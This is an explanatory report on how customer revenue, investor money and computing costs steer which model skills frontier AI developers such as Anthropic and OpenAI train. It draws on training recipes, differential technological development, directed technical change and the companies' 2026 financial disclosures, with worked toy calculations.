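# How commercial demand shapes which capabilities frontier AI developers build

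## How can what customers pay for decide what AI learns to do?

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are companies that train AI models at or near the best general performance of the time. One of their models can write software, answer a medical question and draft an advertisement, but not all equally well. The pattern of what a model does well and badly is its capability profile, which depends partly on the company's decisions about which data to use, which tasks the model should practise and which tests it should pass. Carrying out these decisions is expensive, and most of the money comes from commercial demand, meaning what customers, advertisers and investors will pay for now or expect to pay for later.

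Customer demand matters for safety because the skills that earn the most may not be those that help people handle the risks of AI. For example, a company could sell a lot of automated programming but very little good advice about its effects on the world.

### Where a developer chooses skills

Training begins with a very large collection of text, from which the model learns to predict what comes next. The developer chooses how much of each kind of text to include. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes a model whose developers wanted it to be good at German. They started from a published recipe in which all the non-English languages together made up 5% of the text, and raised German alone to 7.2% of the main training phase. Even so, the mixture held about twice as much computer code as German text.

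Many developers now add a further training stage, called midtraining, to prepare a model for particular kinds of work. Most say little about what goes into it. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026) describes a full recipe from the chip maker NVIDIA for coding agents, which are models that carry out many-step software tasks on their own. Three quarters of the training text consisted of software projects, proposed changes to them, edit histories, system logs and records of agents using tools. With midtraining, the smaller of two models solved 64.5% of the problems on SWE-bench Verified, a test built from real software faults, compared with 60.7% without it. Later training was identical in both cases. On a version of the test that covers several programming languages, midtraining raised the model's score from 55.8% to 62.8%.

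In a shorter trial, the team left out the agent records, about a tenth of the data mixture, and most of the gain on SWE-bench Verified disappeared. A fairly small amount of the right data can therefore improve a skill substantially.

Training for agent skills can also weaken a model's other abilities. Singhal and colleagues used a fifth of the training mixture to repeat earlier, general text so that the model would not lose what it already knew, and they found that the best training setting for agent skills was not the best one for preserving general ability. *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), on a coding model from the Chinese company Alibaba, describes a similar compromise. The developers added only as much artificial data as the model needed "to reliably perform common user tasks", because too much would make it over-specialised. The tasks that users commonly bring therefore directly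 influence the training data, whether or not those users pay.

The next stage, post-training, shapes the skills and behaviour of a model that has already learned from large text collections. Developers first train the model to imitate good examples. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a grader (a test, a program or another model) scores the attempt, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. Developers buy many of these tasks from outside firms. Which skills they train depends on how easy the results are to grade as well as on demand. A program can check within seconds whether code runs, but nobody can score a forecast about 2035 until that year.

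What customers pay for can also influence what AI learns through the tests developers aim at. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), from a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, points out that a good metric tends to speed up progress on whatever it measures, both because it allows automated learning and because developers treat it as a target. OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) tests models on work from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US economic output. Human experts compare a model's work with a professional's. OpenAI presents it as the successor to market-based tests such as SWE-Lancer, which uses freelance programming jobs and the sums clients paid for them. GDPval shows which kind of progress OpenAI wants to be able to measure, though it doesn't prove that the company trains its models towards the test.

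Developers respond to demand most directly when they choose which products to keep and where to assign staff and computing time. In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would close Sora, its video-generation app, to focus its staff and computing power, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026) reports that Fidji Simo, the head of its applications business, had told employees the week before that the company was pausing "side quests" to concentrate on coding and business users. OpenAI later wound down its Atlas web browser and moved resources to Codex, its coding agent, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Reset*.

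OpenAI had motives besides revenue for dropping Sora. The app used a lot of scarce computing power and its downloads had fallen by 45% by January, but it had also drawn complaints about deepfakes and exposed the company to copyright disputes ahead of a possible stock-market listing. OpenAI still kept the Sora researchers working on the underlying skill of simulating the physical world, now for robotics.

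### Skills that help people manage AI risk

A safety-relevant skill is a model ability that helps people foresee, prevent or manage risks from AI. Finding errors in another model's work is one example, and reporting one's own uncertainty accurately is another. The philosopher William MacAskill offers a longer list in Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, a short note from January 2026 that describes itself as closer to work in progress than to a finished publication. MacAskill sorts AI capabilities into those that pose major risks, those that are simply good to have (cancer screening, for instance) and those that help society respond to the risks of other AI. Five examples make up the last group:

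- Forecasting and strategic foresight, so that decision-makers know what is coming, including which AI capabilities will arrive next.
- Policy analysis and advice, which would show governments what responses they have and what each would probably do.
- Ethical deliberation. New technology will raise hard questions, such as whether digital minds can feel, and AI could help people reason about them or gather the views of far more citizens than is now practical.
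- Help in making trades and agreements, by finding deals that would benefit both sides, whether the parties are AI companies or governments.
- Rapid education, to bring leaders and the public up to date when events move very fast.

MacAskill calls this set "artificial wisdom" and would like models to become superhuman at it, as they already are at chess, before more general or more dangerous systems exist. The note suggests that governments could pay for such skills through grants, prizes and advance purchase commitments.

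MacAskill places the ability to do AI research and development among the most dangerous capabilities. The argument is that once AI can fully automate this work, progress could become too fast for anyone to respond. This is awkward for a company that sells coding agents, because machine-learning engineering largely consists of writing and testing software. MacAskill would restrict only large training runs aimed at automating AI research or at other potentially catastrophic technologies, and concedes that regulators may be unable to define precisely which capabilities they are prohibiting.

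People disagree about which skills belong on the protective list. Like MacAskill's note, *AI Tools for Existential Security* includes forecasting and negotiation, but it adds automated AI safety research, stronger information security and systems that monitor for dangerous pathogens. Automating safety research is very close to the ability MacAskill fears most, because a model that can run safety experiments can probably run other machine-learning experiments too. Forethought also warns that coordination tools could help a small clique gain and hold power, and that tools for making binding commitments could be used for extortion.

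### Differential development

These lists draw on an older idea. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) wrote that if a technology is feasible and has large commercial potential, it is probably impossible to stop people from developing it. But people can still influence how fast each technology arrives and perhaps the order in which they arrive. He used the term "differential technological development" for slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. For example, vaccines should come before biological weapons. Applied to AI, this means influencing the order of capabilities so that the protective ones come first.

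The physicist and writer Michael Nielsen doubts that anyone can sort technologies so neatly. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, Nielsen (2024) observes that Bostrom's own 2002 list of protective technologies included surveillance, which many people regard as a tool of tyranny, and superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Bostrom reasoned that superintelligence would help humanity survive nanotechnology, then a more prominent worry. Nielsen suspects that few people would now call work on superintelligence a safety measure. Missile shields are also hard to classify, because a shield protects a country but may also tempt it to strike first. Existing technologies, such as flame-retardant building materials, are often clear enough to classify. New technologies are much harder to classify by their long-run effects, and Nielsen wants diverse and independent evaluators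 to keep revisiting the classifications.

Nielsen also disputes the premise about markets. Public opposition made some potentially lucrative kinds of nuclear technology so expensive to develop that companies largely avoided them. If that is right, public opinion and policy can change a technology's commercial potential, and therefore what developers find worth building.

Forethought estimates that a deliberate push might speed up obviously profitable applications by only a few weeks or months, because companies are already rushing to build them, but might speed up those with weaker incentives by many months or even years. Even small gains could matter if they mean a protective skill arrives before the danger it addresses. However, Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) notes that donors may fund work that companies would have done anyway, and that cheaper automation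 may later make the effort trivial to repeat.

### Directed technical change

The economist John Hicks argued in 1932 that when something needed for production, such as labour, is expensive, inventors look for ways to use less of it. In the modern version of this theory, called directed technical change, research goes to the uses with the largest expected profit. *Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, 2002) separates two forces. A price effect draws invention towards whatever is scarce, while a market size effect draws it towards whatever is abundant, because there are more buyers for the result.

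A small calculation shows how strongly profit can tilt the choice. Suppose that spending an amount *x* on a skill improves it by the square root of *x*, so that each further step costs more than the last. Let *v* be the skill's private value, the income that the developer collects for each unit of improvement. The developer's profit is *v*√*x* − *x*. It is highest at the point where one more dollar of spending brings in exactly one more dollar, which happens when *x* = *v*²/4. Spending rises with the square of the private value. With invented numbers for two skills:

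| Skill | Private value (*v*) | Spending (*v*²/4) | Improvement (√*x*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Forecasting | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Forecasting, after its value doubles | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Coding is worth four times as much as forecasting and gets sixteen times the money. If someone doubles the private value of forecasting, perhaps by promising to buy it, coding gets only four times the money. The gap in skill is smaller, at four to one before the change and two to one after. A developer with a fixed budget would divide it in the same ratios, but the extra money for forecasting would come out of coding.

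The calculation assumes a developer that cares only about profit and knows in advance what each skill will earn. It also assumes that both skills are equally hard to improve, that work on one doesn't improve the other, and that every unit of improvement sells for the same price. The square root was chosen for convenience. With a cube root, where returns to spending fall off faster, coding would get eight times the money instead of sixteen. If improvement grew with the two-thirds power of spending, coding would get sixty-four times the money.

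Real models break these assumptions. General training improves many skills at once, which should narrow the gap, but past progress in a field often makes further progress there easier, so an early lead can grow. The exact ratios are therefore unreliable. It is more certain that developers put disproportionately more money into the skill that earns more, and that a moderate change in what the lower-earning skill earns can shift the balance considerably.

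This is a problem only when what a developer can earn from a capability differs from its value to society. Suppose that better forecasting is worth 4 to society as a whole, but the developer can collect only 1, because most of the benefit goes to people who never pay. The developer then spends a sixteenth of what would be best for society. *Distorted Innovation* (Acemoglu, 2023) analyses such gaps, as well as how products that sell far above their cost attract innovation. In the 2010s, Americans spent about $10 billion a year on antibiotics and more than $30 billion on dietary supplements, though no well-established studies show that the supplements work.

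Acemoglu still thinks that companies are better than governments at experimenting with new methods, and argues for correcting the measurable distortions without asking officials to choose which technologies should succeed. The paper's estimates suggest sizable distortions in industrial automation, health care and energy, but do not cover AI developers' choices between one model skill and another. Acemoglu lists prestige as a distorting force alongside profit. Many AI researchers most admire systems that match humans at a task, which draws work towards automation and away from tools that help people do their own jobs.

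### Speed, order and safety research

Arguments about AI policy often conflate three questions: how fast AI advances overall, which skills advance first, and how much developers spend on safety research. OpenAI's announcements on the day it closed Sora related to all three. Closing the app changed which skills would get staff and computing power. Sam Altman, the chief executive, also handed oversight of safety and security work to two other executives, Axios reported, citing The Information. That changed who was in charge of safety, but not necessarily its budget. The handover was meant to free Altman to raise capital and secure data centres, and more computing power mainly affects overall speed.

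Each of these can change without the others. A developer that doubles its computing power and divides it as before will improve every skill sooner, in much the same order. Safety research, which studies how to make AI systems behave reliably, may make a model more trustworthy without improving its forecasting, and a model that forecasts very well could still deceive its users.

The questions sometimes overlap. Forethought thinks a negotiation tool would probably have little effect on the general pace of AI, but that automating one field of research could help automate others and so bring powerful AI closer. In that case, Forethought would weigh the benefit of having the protective tool early against the preparation time people would lose.

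## Which products earn the money?

Anthropic and OpenAI earn most of their money by selling the use of their models, so their sales best show what customers will pay for. By late 2026 both companies earned more than half of their revenue from businesses, and both were using coding agents to win more of it. Anthropic has published its accounts, but OpenAI's figures come mostly from leaks and executives' remarks and are harder to interpret.

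### Anthropic

Anthropic first disclosed its finances in detail in October 2026, when it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock-market listing. Revenue for the first half of the year was $16.29 billion, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier, as Rijo reported in *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (2026). An amended filing a week later showed third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion, more than the first two quarters combined, according to Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026).

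*Anthropic*, a profile by Sacra, which researches technology companies, divides the $33.2 billion in revenue from the first nine months by how customers paid. Fees based on the amount of model use made up 79%, and subscriptions 21%. Both groups can include businesses and individuals, since a small firm may buy fixed-price seats and a lone programmer may pay by use. Still, the split seems close to the one between businesses and individuals, because an analyst in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* also puts the enterprise share at roughly 80%.

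Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from a small share of its customers. About 11,900 customers each spent at least $100,000 in the year to September and together supplied 74% of revenue, while some 40 million smaller customers supplied the rest. The five largest customers alone accounted for about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of the year, according to Nolan's *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (2026). If Anthropic weighs requests for improvements by the revenue behind them, the 11,900 large customers count for far more than all the others combined.

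It is harder to say how much of this comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, because customers can use it within a subscription or pay for it by use. The prospectus does show that some Claude Code users spend far more than people who don't use it. Enterprise plan users without Claude Code average less than $75 a month, according to Rijo's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (2026). *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026), from the Chinese business site Huxiu, reports that the top 5% of Claude Code users on the plan, ranked by spending, average about 20 times as much, or up to $1,500. The typical gap must be smaller, because these figures compare the average of one group with the highest spenders in the other.

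DoNews' *Codex开始“反杀”Claude Code了吗？* (2026) cites outside estimates that Claude Code's annualised revenue was about $15 billion in mid-August, up from about $2.5 billion in February. Annualised revenue is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, not the money earned over a year. Sacra estimates that Anthropic's total annualised revenue was $65 billion in July, so Claude Code would have supplied a little under a quarter of it.

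Coding as a whole probably earns more than that, because other companies' programming tools also run on Anthropic's models. In *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) cites an August 2025 report that two such tools, Cursor and GitHub Copilot, supplied $1.2 billion of Anthropic's annual revenue, which was then about $4 billion. Claude Code now competes with both. Willison thinks AI developers have realised they can earn more by selling to customers directly.

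### OpenAI

OpenAI took in $5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and $6.7 billion in the second, according to Sacra's *OpenAI*. In the third quarter Anthropic's revenue was about 1.7 times OpenAI's, Huxiu reports, which implies roughly $10 billion for OpenAI. The money comes from several kinds of product:

- ChatGPT subscriptions cost individuals in the United States between $8 and $500 a month, and most business seats cost $20 to $125. In early December OpenAI announced that it had passed 100 million paying users.
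- Developers pay by use to build OpenAI's models into their own software. Early in 2026 this business added about $1 billion of annualised revenue in a single month, but The Decoder points out that its share of the total remained unclear.
- Codex, the coding agent, and ChatGPT Work, an agent for office tasks, together had more than 40 million weekly users by October, according to Sina Tech's *Tibo的Codex翻盘记* (2026). Business customers get some use of them with each seat and buy credits for more, so their revenue falls partly under subscriptions and partly under usage fees.
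- Advertising in ChatGPT was running at about $3 billion a year by early December, around 6% of the total. OpenAI also earns some licensing income, chiefly from Microsoft.

In September 2026, Mills reported in *Scoop* (2026) that OpenAI's annualised revenue appeared to be nearing $70 billion. About a week later, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) put it at $50 billion. The figures differ because sales through partners were counted differently in each.

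Suppose a customer pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud provider, and the provider keeps $20. Anthropic records $100 of revenue and a $20 expense. On certain sales through partners, OpenAI records only the $80 it receives. Both companies end up with $80, and both methods comply with US accounting rules. The $70 billion figure was an attempt to restate OpenAI's revenue by Anthropic's method, for investors who wanted to compare the two.

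By that method the companies were almost level at the end of September, because Anthropic's annualised revenue was then about $71 billion. The gap then widened, as Anthropic's figure rose by another $10 billion in October while OpenAI's was still about $50 billion at the end of November, about 20% below its internal target (Forlini, *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, 2026).

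Another weakness of annualised figures is that they depend on the period chosen. According to Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, OpenAI adds its income from active subscriptions to a projection of how much customers will use its products. Its $3 billion figure for advertising assumes that every day brings in as much as Cyber Monday, one of the busiest online shopping days of the year.

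### Google, Meta and Moonshot AI

Some developers depend much less on selling their models. Google earns most of its money from advertising, and it can put its Gemini models into products that people already use, such as its search engine, its office software and Android phones. It also gains when its competitor Anthropic does well, because it has invested in the company, supplies it with computing power and sells access to Claude through its own cloud service. Even so, Google offers a coding agent called Antigravity to compete for programmers. When it launched Gemini 4 Argon in October, it charged developers a fifth of what OpenAI charged for GPT-6 Astra.

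Meta earns nearly all its revenue from advertising on its social networks. It has released some models with open weights, so anyone can download and run them without paying Meta for each use. A better model can still pay for itself by making Meta's apps more engaging or its advertising more effective.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI also publishes its weights, but has no social network to fund it. Other firms, including American hosting companies, sell access to its Kimi models. Sacra notes that Cursor built its own coding model on Kimi K2.5, which gave it more control over its costs. Publishing the weights therefore helps Anthropic customers such as Cursor depend less on Anthropic, and coding is one of the first areas where this has happened.

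### Why agents earn more than chat

Developers charge for their models by the token, a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word, with a higher rate for tokens the model writes than for those it reads. A chat question usually needs a single reply, while an agent fixing a software fault may call the model a hundred times as it reads files, edits them, runs tests and corrects its mistakes. At each step the model must reread the task and the record of earlier steps.

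In October 2026 OpenAI charged $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written for GPT-6.1 Sol, one of its mid-priced models. The company charged $0.10 per million for recently read text that it had kept in a cache. The table applies these prices to invented but plausible workloads. At each of its 100 steps, the agent reads 50,000 tokens and writes 1,000.

| Work | Tokens read | Tokens written | Price |
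|---|---|---|---|
| One chat question | 1,000 | 500 | $0.007 |
| One agent task, nothing cached | 5 million | 100,000 | $11.00 |
| One agent task, 90% of reading cached | 5 million | 100,000 | $2.45 |

Even with the cache, the agent task brings in 350 times as much revenue as the question. Someone who asks 50 questions a day uses about $10 worth of tokens in a month. An engineer who assigns ten such tasks a day for 20 working days uses $490 worth.

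A developer earns more from extra use only if it charges for that use, and many individual plans don't fully do so. Willison paid $200 for a month of subscriptions to Claude Code and Codex and used tokens that would have cost $2,180 at list prices. Businesses used to get similar bargains, but Anthropic moved its Enterprise plan to $20 a seat plus list prices for use, which it says happened in November 2025. OpenAI made a similar change in April 2026. Willison argues that coding agents and this business pricing together finally turned popularity into revenue. In February, ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users but only about 50 million consumer subscribers.

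Prices per token are also falling fast. In March 2023 OpenAI charged $30 per million input tokens for GPT-4, fifteen times the price of GPT-6.1 Sol. Anthropic estimates that its own price cuts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026. To keep growing, developers need customers to give the models much more work, so they have a reason to train models for long tasks. Longer tasks also cost more to run, so higher revenue doesn't necessarily mean higher profit.

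### How the companies responded

OpenAI's decisions to close Sora and Atlas freed resources for coding and business products, which it is also combining with ChatGPT. In July 2026 the Codex desktop app, a tool for programmers, became the new ChatGPT desktop app. OpenAI also plans to merge ChatGPT's chat with ChatGPT Work. Anthropic began a similar merger in September, joining its Claude chat app with Claude Cowork, an agent for office work that it had released in January. Users can now start with a simple question and hand over a long task in the same conversation, which makes it easy to move from cheap use to expensive use.

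In December Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told employees that until the company goes public, the number of users would no longer be its most important measure. Huxiu reports that the new measure is "time-discounted revenue", which favours work that brings in money soon. This is unusually direct evidence that revenue sets priorities at OpenAI, although a company-wide target doesn't show which tasks its researchers train models on. In the same week OpenAI reversed a decision to stop supplying its models to Cursor, which competes with Codex and now belongs to the business empire of Elon Musk, who had sued OpenAI.

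Computing power has also gone to coding tools. In May Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for capacity, and said the deal would let it raise usage limits for Claude Code and developers. Willison infers that the capacity would mostly serve customers rather than train new models.

Willison also sorted the two companies' job openings that month into categories he chose himself. Sales and support for large organisations made up 229 of OpenAI's 703 openings (33%) and 105 of Anthropic's 390 (27%). Openings show where a company wants to grow, not how its current staff spend their time, and these are better evidence about selling than about training. A large sales force may later influence training by passing on customers' requests.

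The benchmarks that developers advertise are a less reliable guide to their priorities. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), an analysis for investors, notes that OpenAI no longer reports its scores on SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on real software faults. OpenAI was promoting Codex heavily to businesses that year, so it had not lost interest in coding. Companies can drop a test because models already score near the maximum, or because a competitor scores higher.

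### Complaints about cost

Many customers doubt that agents are worth what they cost. An AI consultant described a client that had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month, according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO*. That story is second-hand, but the consultancy Bain surveyed nearly 1,000 companies, and 40% reported that AI had cut their costs by less than 10%. Sam Altman called concern over costs "the most fair criticism of AI so far."

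Uber used up its 2026 AI budget within a few months, mostly on Claude Code. Willison doesn't find this alarming, since Uber set the budget before the tool became really useful. Willison also sees it as a sign of strong demand when customers complain about a price but still pay it. But Uber's chief operating officer said it was hard to connect the company's heavy use of Claude Code with more useful features for its customers. If other companies have the same difficulty, some of the demand for coding agents could prove temporary.

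Complaints about cost can also change what developers try to improve. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* predicted that Anthropic would prioritize making Claude Code cheaper over making it more capable. Anthropic later told investors that Claude Opus 5.5 had reduced customers' cost per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5. OpenAI hoped to benefit from the same complaints. According to Quartz (2026), OpenAI chair Bret Taylor told staff in July that heavy Claude Code users were looking for alternatives after receiving "a very high bill".

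Claude Code's growth slowed over the summer. It grew 5.2% in the four weeks to August 10, compared with 20.8% for Codex, according to the tracking firm TickerTrends. The first customers were programmers, who could quickly check whether an agent had done the job, and most of the easiest to win over had already signed up.

Demand also doesn't guarantee that a developer will succeed in building what customers want. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, when it had strong commercial reasons to improve at coding. On an independent test of coding agents by the firm Artificial Analysis, the model only matched GPT-6 Astra from two months earlier, and it trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. In early December, GPT-6.2 Astra took 5.9% of estimated spending on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can easily switch between models, compared with 23.9% for GPT-6 Astra at the same point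 after its release.

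## How does revenue pay for the next model?

Sales pay for computing power, which helps produce better models, which in turn bring more sales. Because of this cycle, called the revenue-to-compute loop, a developer that turns down profitable work today may have a weaker model to sell next year. In *An update on AI's most important number*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, Josh You and Lynette Bye (2026) also include investors in the loop, because revenue growth persuades them to pay for more computing power.

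### One turn of the loop

*Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic had $16.3 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026 and spent $2.4 billion running its models for customers. That left about 85 cents of each dollar, up from about 12 cents a year earlier, because revenue grew fourteenfold while the cost of serving customers little more than doubled.

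Much of what remains goes to research computing, which Kahn puts at $9.7 billion for the half-year. Researchers use it to train the finished model, test new methods on smaller models, generate practice tasks and train versions that never go on sale.

How much a better model adds to sales is harder to measure. Like Willison, You and Bye point to coding agents, which they suggest became useful enough to raise sales around the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. Anthropic's annualised revenue more than tripled in the next full quarter. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) attributes Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter partly to users' dislike of several Opus models at a time when OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was impressive. Neither case isolates the effect of a better model, because sales also grow as more people learn to use existing models. You and Bye expect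 revenue would keep rising for a while even if the models stopped improving.

More computing power can also raise sales without any improvement in the model. The analyst Nick Patience cites a November survey in which 62% of companies using Claude said that usage limits or capacity shortages had slowed or blocked their work in the previous 30 days. The figure was 37% for ChatGPT and 32% for Gemini. Anthropic could presumably have sold more of the same model with more chips. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, the company plans to grow from 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in 2025 to more than 15 in 2028. Parekh quotes The Information's view that each server switched on sooner "could be wildly profitable."

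While chips are scarce, a developer has to divide them between serving customers and doing research. Using more of them for customers this month leaves fewer for experiments, but earns money to buy more chips later.

### What investors pay for

Anthropic's revenue could not at first pay for its computing. In the first nine months of 2025, the company spent $4.4 billion on computing and infrastructure and took in $2.5 billion of revenue, according to Sacra. Investors had to cover the difference, as well as salaries. In the same months of 2026, the company spent $18.8 billion on computing and infrastructure and took in $33.2 billion of revenue.

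Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, as Josh You shows in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. OpenAI's computing costs have roughly tripled each year.

Anthropic now uses investors' money mostly as a reserve, which lets it sign very large contracts for future capacity. Mowshowitz calculates from the prospectus that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it. In the first half of 2026, its business brought in $3.9 billion more cash than it used, so customers were already paying the running costs.

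How much a company can raise depends on what investors expect it to sell. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $80 billion in October 2026, and the price of its shares rose with it:

| Date (2026) | Money raised | Value of the company | Share of the company sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | $30 billion | $380 billion | 7.9% |
| May | $65 billion | $965 billion | 6.7% |
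| November (stock-market listing) | $81.3 billion | about $1.5 trillion | about 5.4% |

Investors paid more each time for a smaller part of the company. Some of the November money may have gone to earlier shareholders, because the prospectus also allowed them to sell shares in the listing.

Lenders also pay for data centres. In June a group including the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone set out to raise about $35 billion to give Anthropic more than a gigawatt of capacity, according to Tech Times' *Anthropic AI Safety Warning Meets $35B Compute Deal* (2026). By October lenders were becoming noticeably more fearful about the AI boom, Hoffman (2026) reported in *The AI boom's next bottleneck is money, not chips*. Hutcheson (2026) used Anthropic as a case study in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* and concluded that finance is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in computing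 power.

Both could be right, since the leading developers can raise money more easily than the smaller companies that build data centres for them. Patience notes that investors demand a yield of around 15% on unsecured bonds from CoreWeave, one of these smaller companies. Anthropic's contract with another, Nscale, is worth up to $44.6 billion but depends on finance that nobody has yet found.

A developer can raise money to build a capability before anyone buys it, but it must persuade investors that customers will eventually pay for it.

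### Does each dollar of computing bring in two?

Anthropic told investors that it earns more than two dollars of revenue for every dollar it spends on computing infrastructure. This is hard to reconcile with Kahn's figures. If the company spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and $9.7 billion on research computing, it spent $12.1 billion to earn $16.3 billion, or $1.35 of revenue for each dollar.

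Sacra's summary of the amended prospectus gives total computing and infrastructure costs for the first nine months and for the third quarter, along with the second-quarter ratio. The remaining figures come from subtraction.

| Period (2026) | Revenue | Computing and infrastructure | Revenue per dollar of computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | $1.40 |
| Second quarter | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $2.08 |
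| First half | $16.3 billion | $8.9 billion | $1.82 |
| Third quarter | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | $1.72 |

The company's statement therefore fits the second quarter, but not the first half as a whole or the third quarter. The ratio fell in the third quarter because Anthropic bought about $5 billion of computing power under short-term contracts. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that the company said such capacity "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its multi-year deals.

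The table also casts doubt on the $9.7 billion figure for research computing, because all computing cost only $8.9 billion. The $9.7 billion was most likely the whole research and development budget, including researchers' pay. Subtracting the $2.4 billion spent on computing for customers from the $8.9 billion total leaves about $6.5 billion for research and any other computing.

On these figures, Anthropic spent roughly a quarter of its computing budget on serving paying customers and up to three-quarters on research. The split is approximate because serving costs may include items besides computing, and the company may count computing for free users elsewhere.

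### Giving up 30% of sales

Suppose Anthropic had favoured skills that customers value less and lost 30% of its sales as a result. Its revenue minus serving costs was about $13.9 billion in the first half of 2026. If serving costs had fallen in proportion to sales, the company would have kept 70% of that, or $9.7 billion. Kahn's figure for research computing is also $9.7 billion, so nothing would have been left for salaries, offices or sales staff.

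The match is a coincidence, and the result is less striking with the smaller estimate of research computing. With $6.5 billion for research and other computing, $3.2 billion would remain, which still wouldn't cover Anthropic's other costs of about $8 billion. The company's actual operating loss for the half-year was about $0.7 billion, and with 30% fewer sales it would have been $4.9 billion.

Even with an operating loss, Anthropic could easily have afforded the lost sales for six months. Some of its largest expenses, such as paying employees in shares, use no cash. The lost sales would have cost about $4.2 billion after the saving on serving costs, and the business was generating $3.9 billion of cash. Anthropic would therefore have nearly broken even in cash, with about $130 billion in reserve.

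Anthropic's contracts make a longer sacrifice much harder. The October prospectus listed at least $475 billion of future cloud purchases, much of which Anthropic must pay for whether or not it uses the capacity. A week later, the amended version put all purchase commitments and leases at $895.4 billion, almost entirely for computing and infrastructure. About $447.5 billion of this falls due before 2031, including $69.8 billion in the year to September 2027. After that year, the payments average about $116 billion a year until 2031.

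If Anthropic's annualised revenue stayed at October's level and the company then gave up 30% of it, it would earn $56 billion a year. That would be $60 billion less than the average payment, even before paying salaries, and $200 billion of reserves would cover the gap for little more than three years. Anthropic probably won't stop growing so suddenly, but it told investors that it must "grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments.

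Many of Anthropic's customers can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice, and at the end of September the company had only $13.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come. It has been offering lower prices to businesses that agree to spend a minimum amount over several years.

Anthropic has some room to cut its costs. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that about $213.8 billion of the company's commitments either depend on conditions, such as a supplier's ability to raise money, or allow one side to withdraw. Two agreements with SpaceX, worth about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, allow either side to leave on 90 days' notice from early 2027. If sales fell, Anthropic could drop this capacity first, but SpaceX could also withdraw it while Anthropic still needed it.

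The loop can also increase the revenue lost by a developer that gives up some sales every year. Suppose a developer gives up 30% of its possible sales each year and always spends the same share of revenue on research computing, and that next year's possible sales rise with the square root of this year's research computing. In the first year, it earns 70% as much as an otherwise identical developer that gives up nothing. In the second year, its model also has less computing power behind it, so it earns 0.7 × √0.7, or 59%, as much. The figure eventually settles at 49%.

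The result depends heavily on the link between computing and sales:

- If extra computing power had no effect on sales, revenue would stay at 70%.
- If sales rose with the 0.8 power of computing instead of the square root, revenue would eventually fall to 17%.
- If investors replaced the missing research money, revenue would stay at 70% however strong the link was.

The 30% itself is an invented number, and the calculation can't show how many customers a developer would really lose by training different skills.

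### If better methods matter more than computing power

Developers can also improve models by finding methods that get more out of the same computing power. This algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years, according to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), an essay by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan. Such progress matters for the loop because a company with better methods could in principle keep up while spending less.

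Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. Outsiders had generally assumed more, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in remarks reported by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). The figure includes reinforcement learning, according to the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). In a reply, Vladimir Nesov notes that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more, since the claim covers only "most" models.

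A run of that size costs little compared with the research budget. Suppose one chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly the training speed of a good Nvidia chip from 2022, and rents for $3 an hour. Then 10²⁶ operations take about 70 million chip-hours and cost about $210 million, or around 3% of the $6.5 billion that Anthropic had for research and other computing in half a year. Even if Anthropic trained several such models, most of the money must have gone elsewhere.

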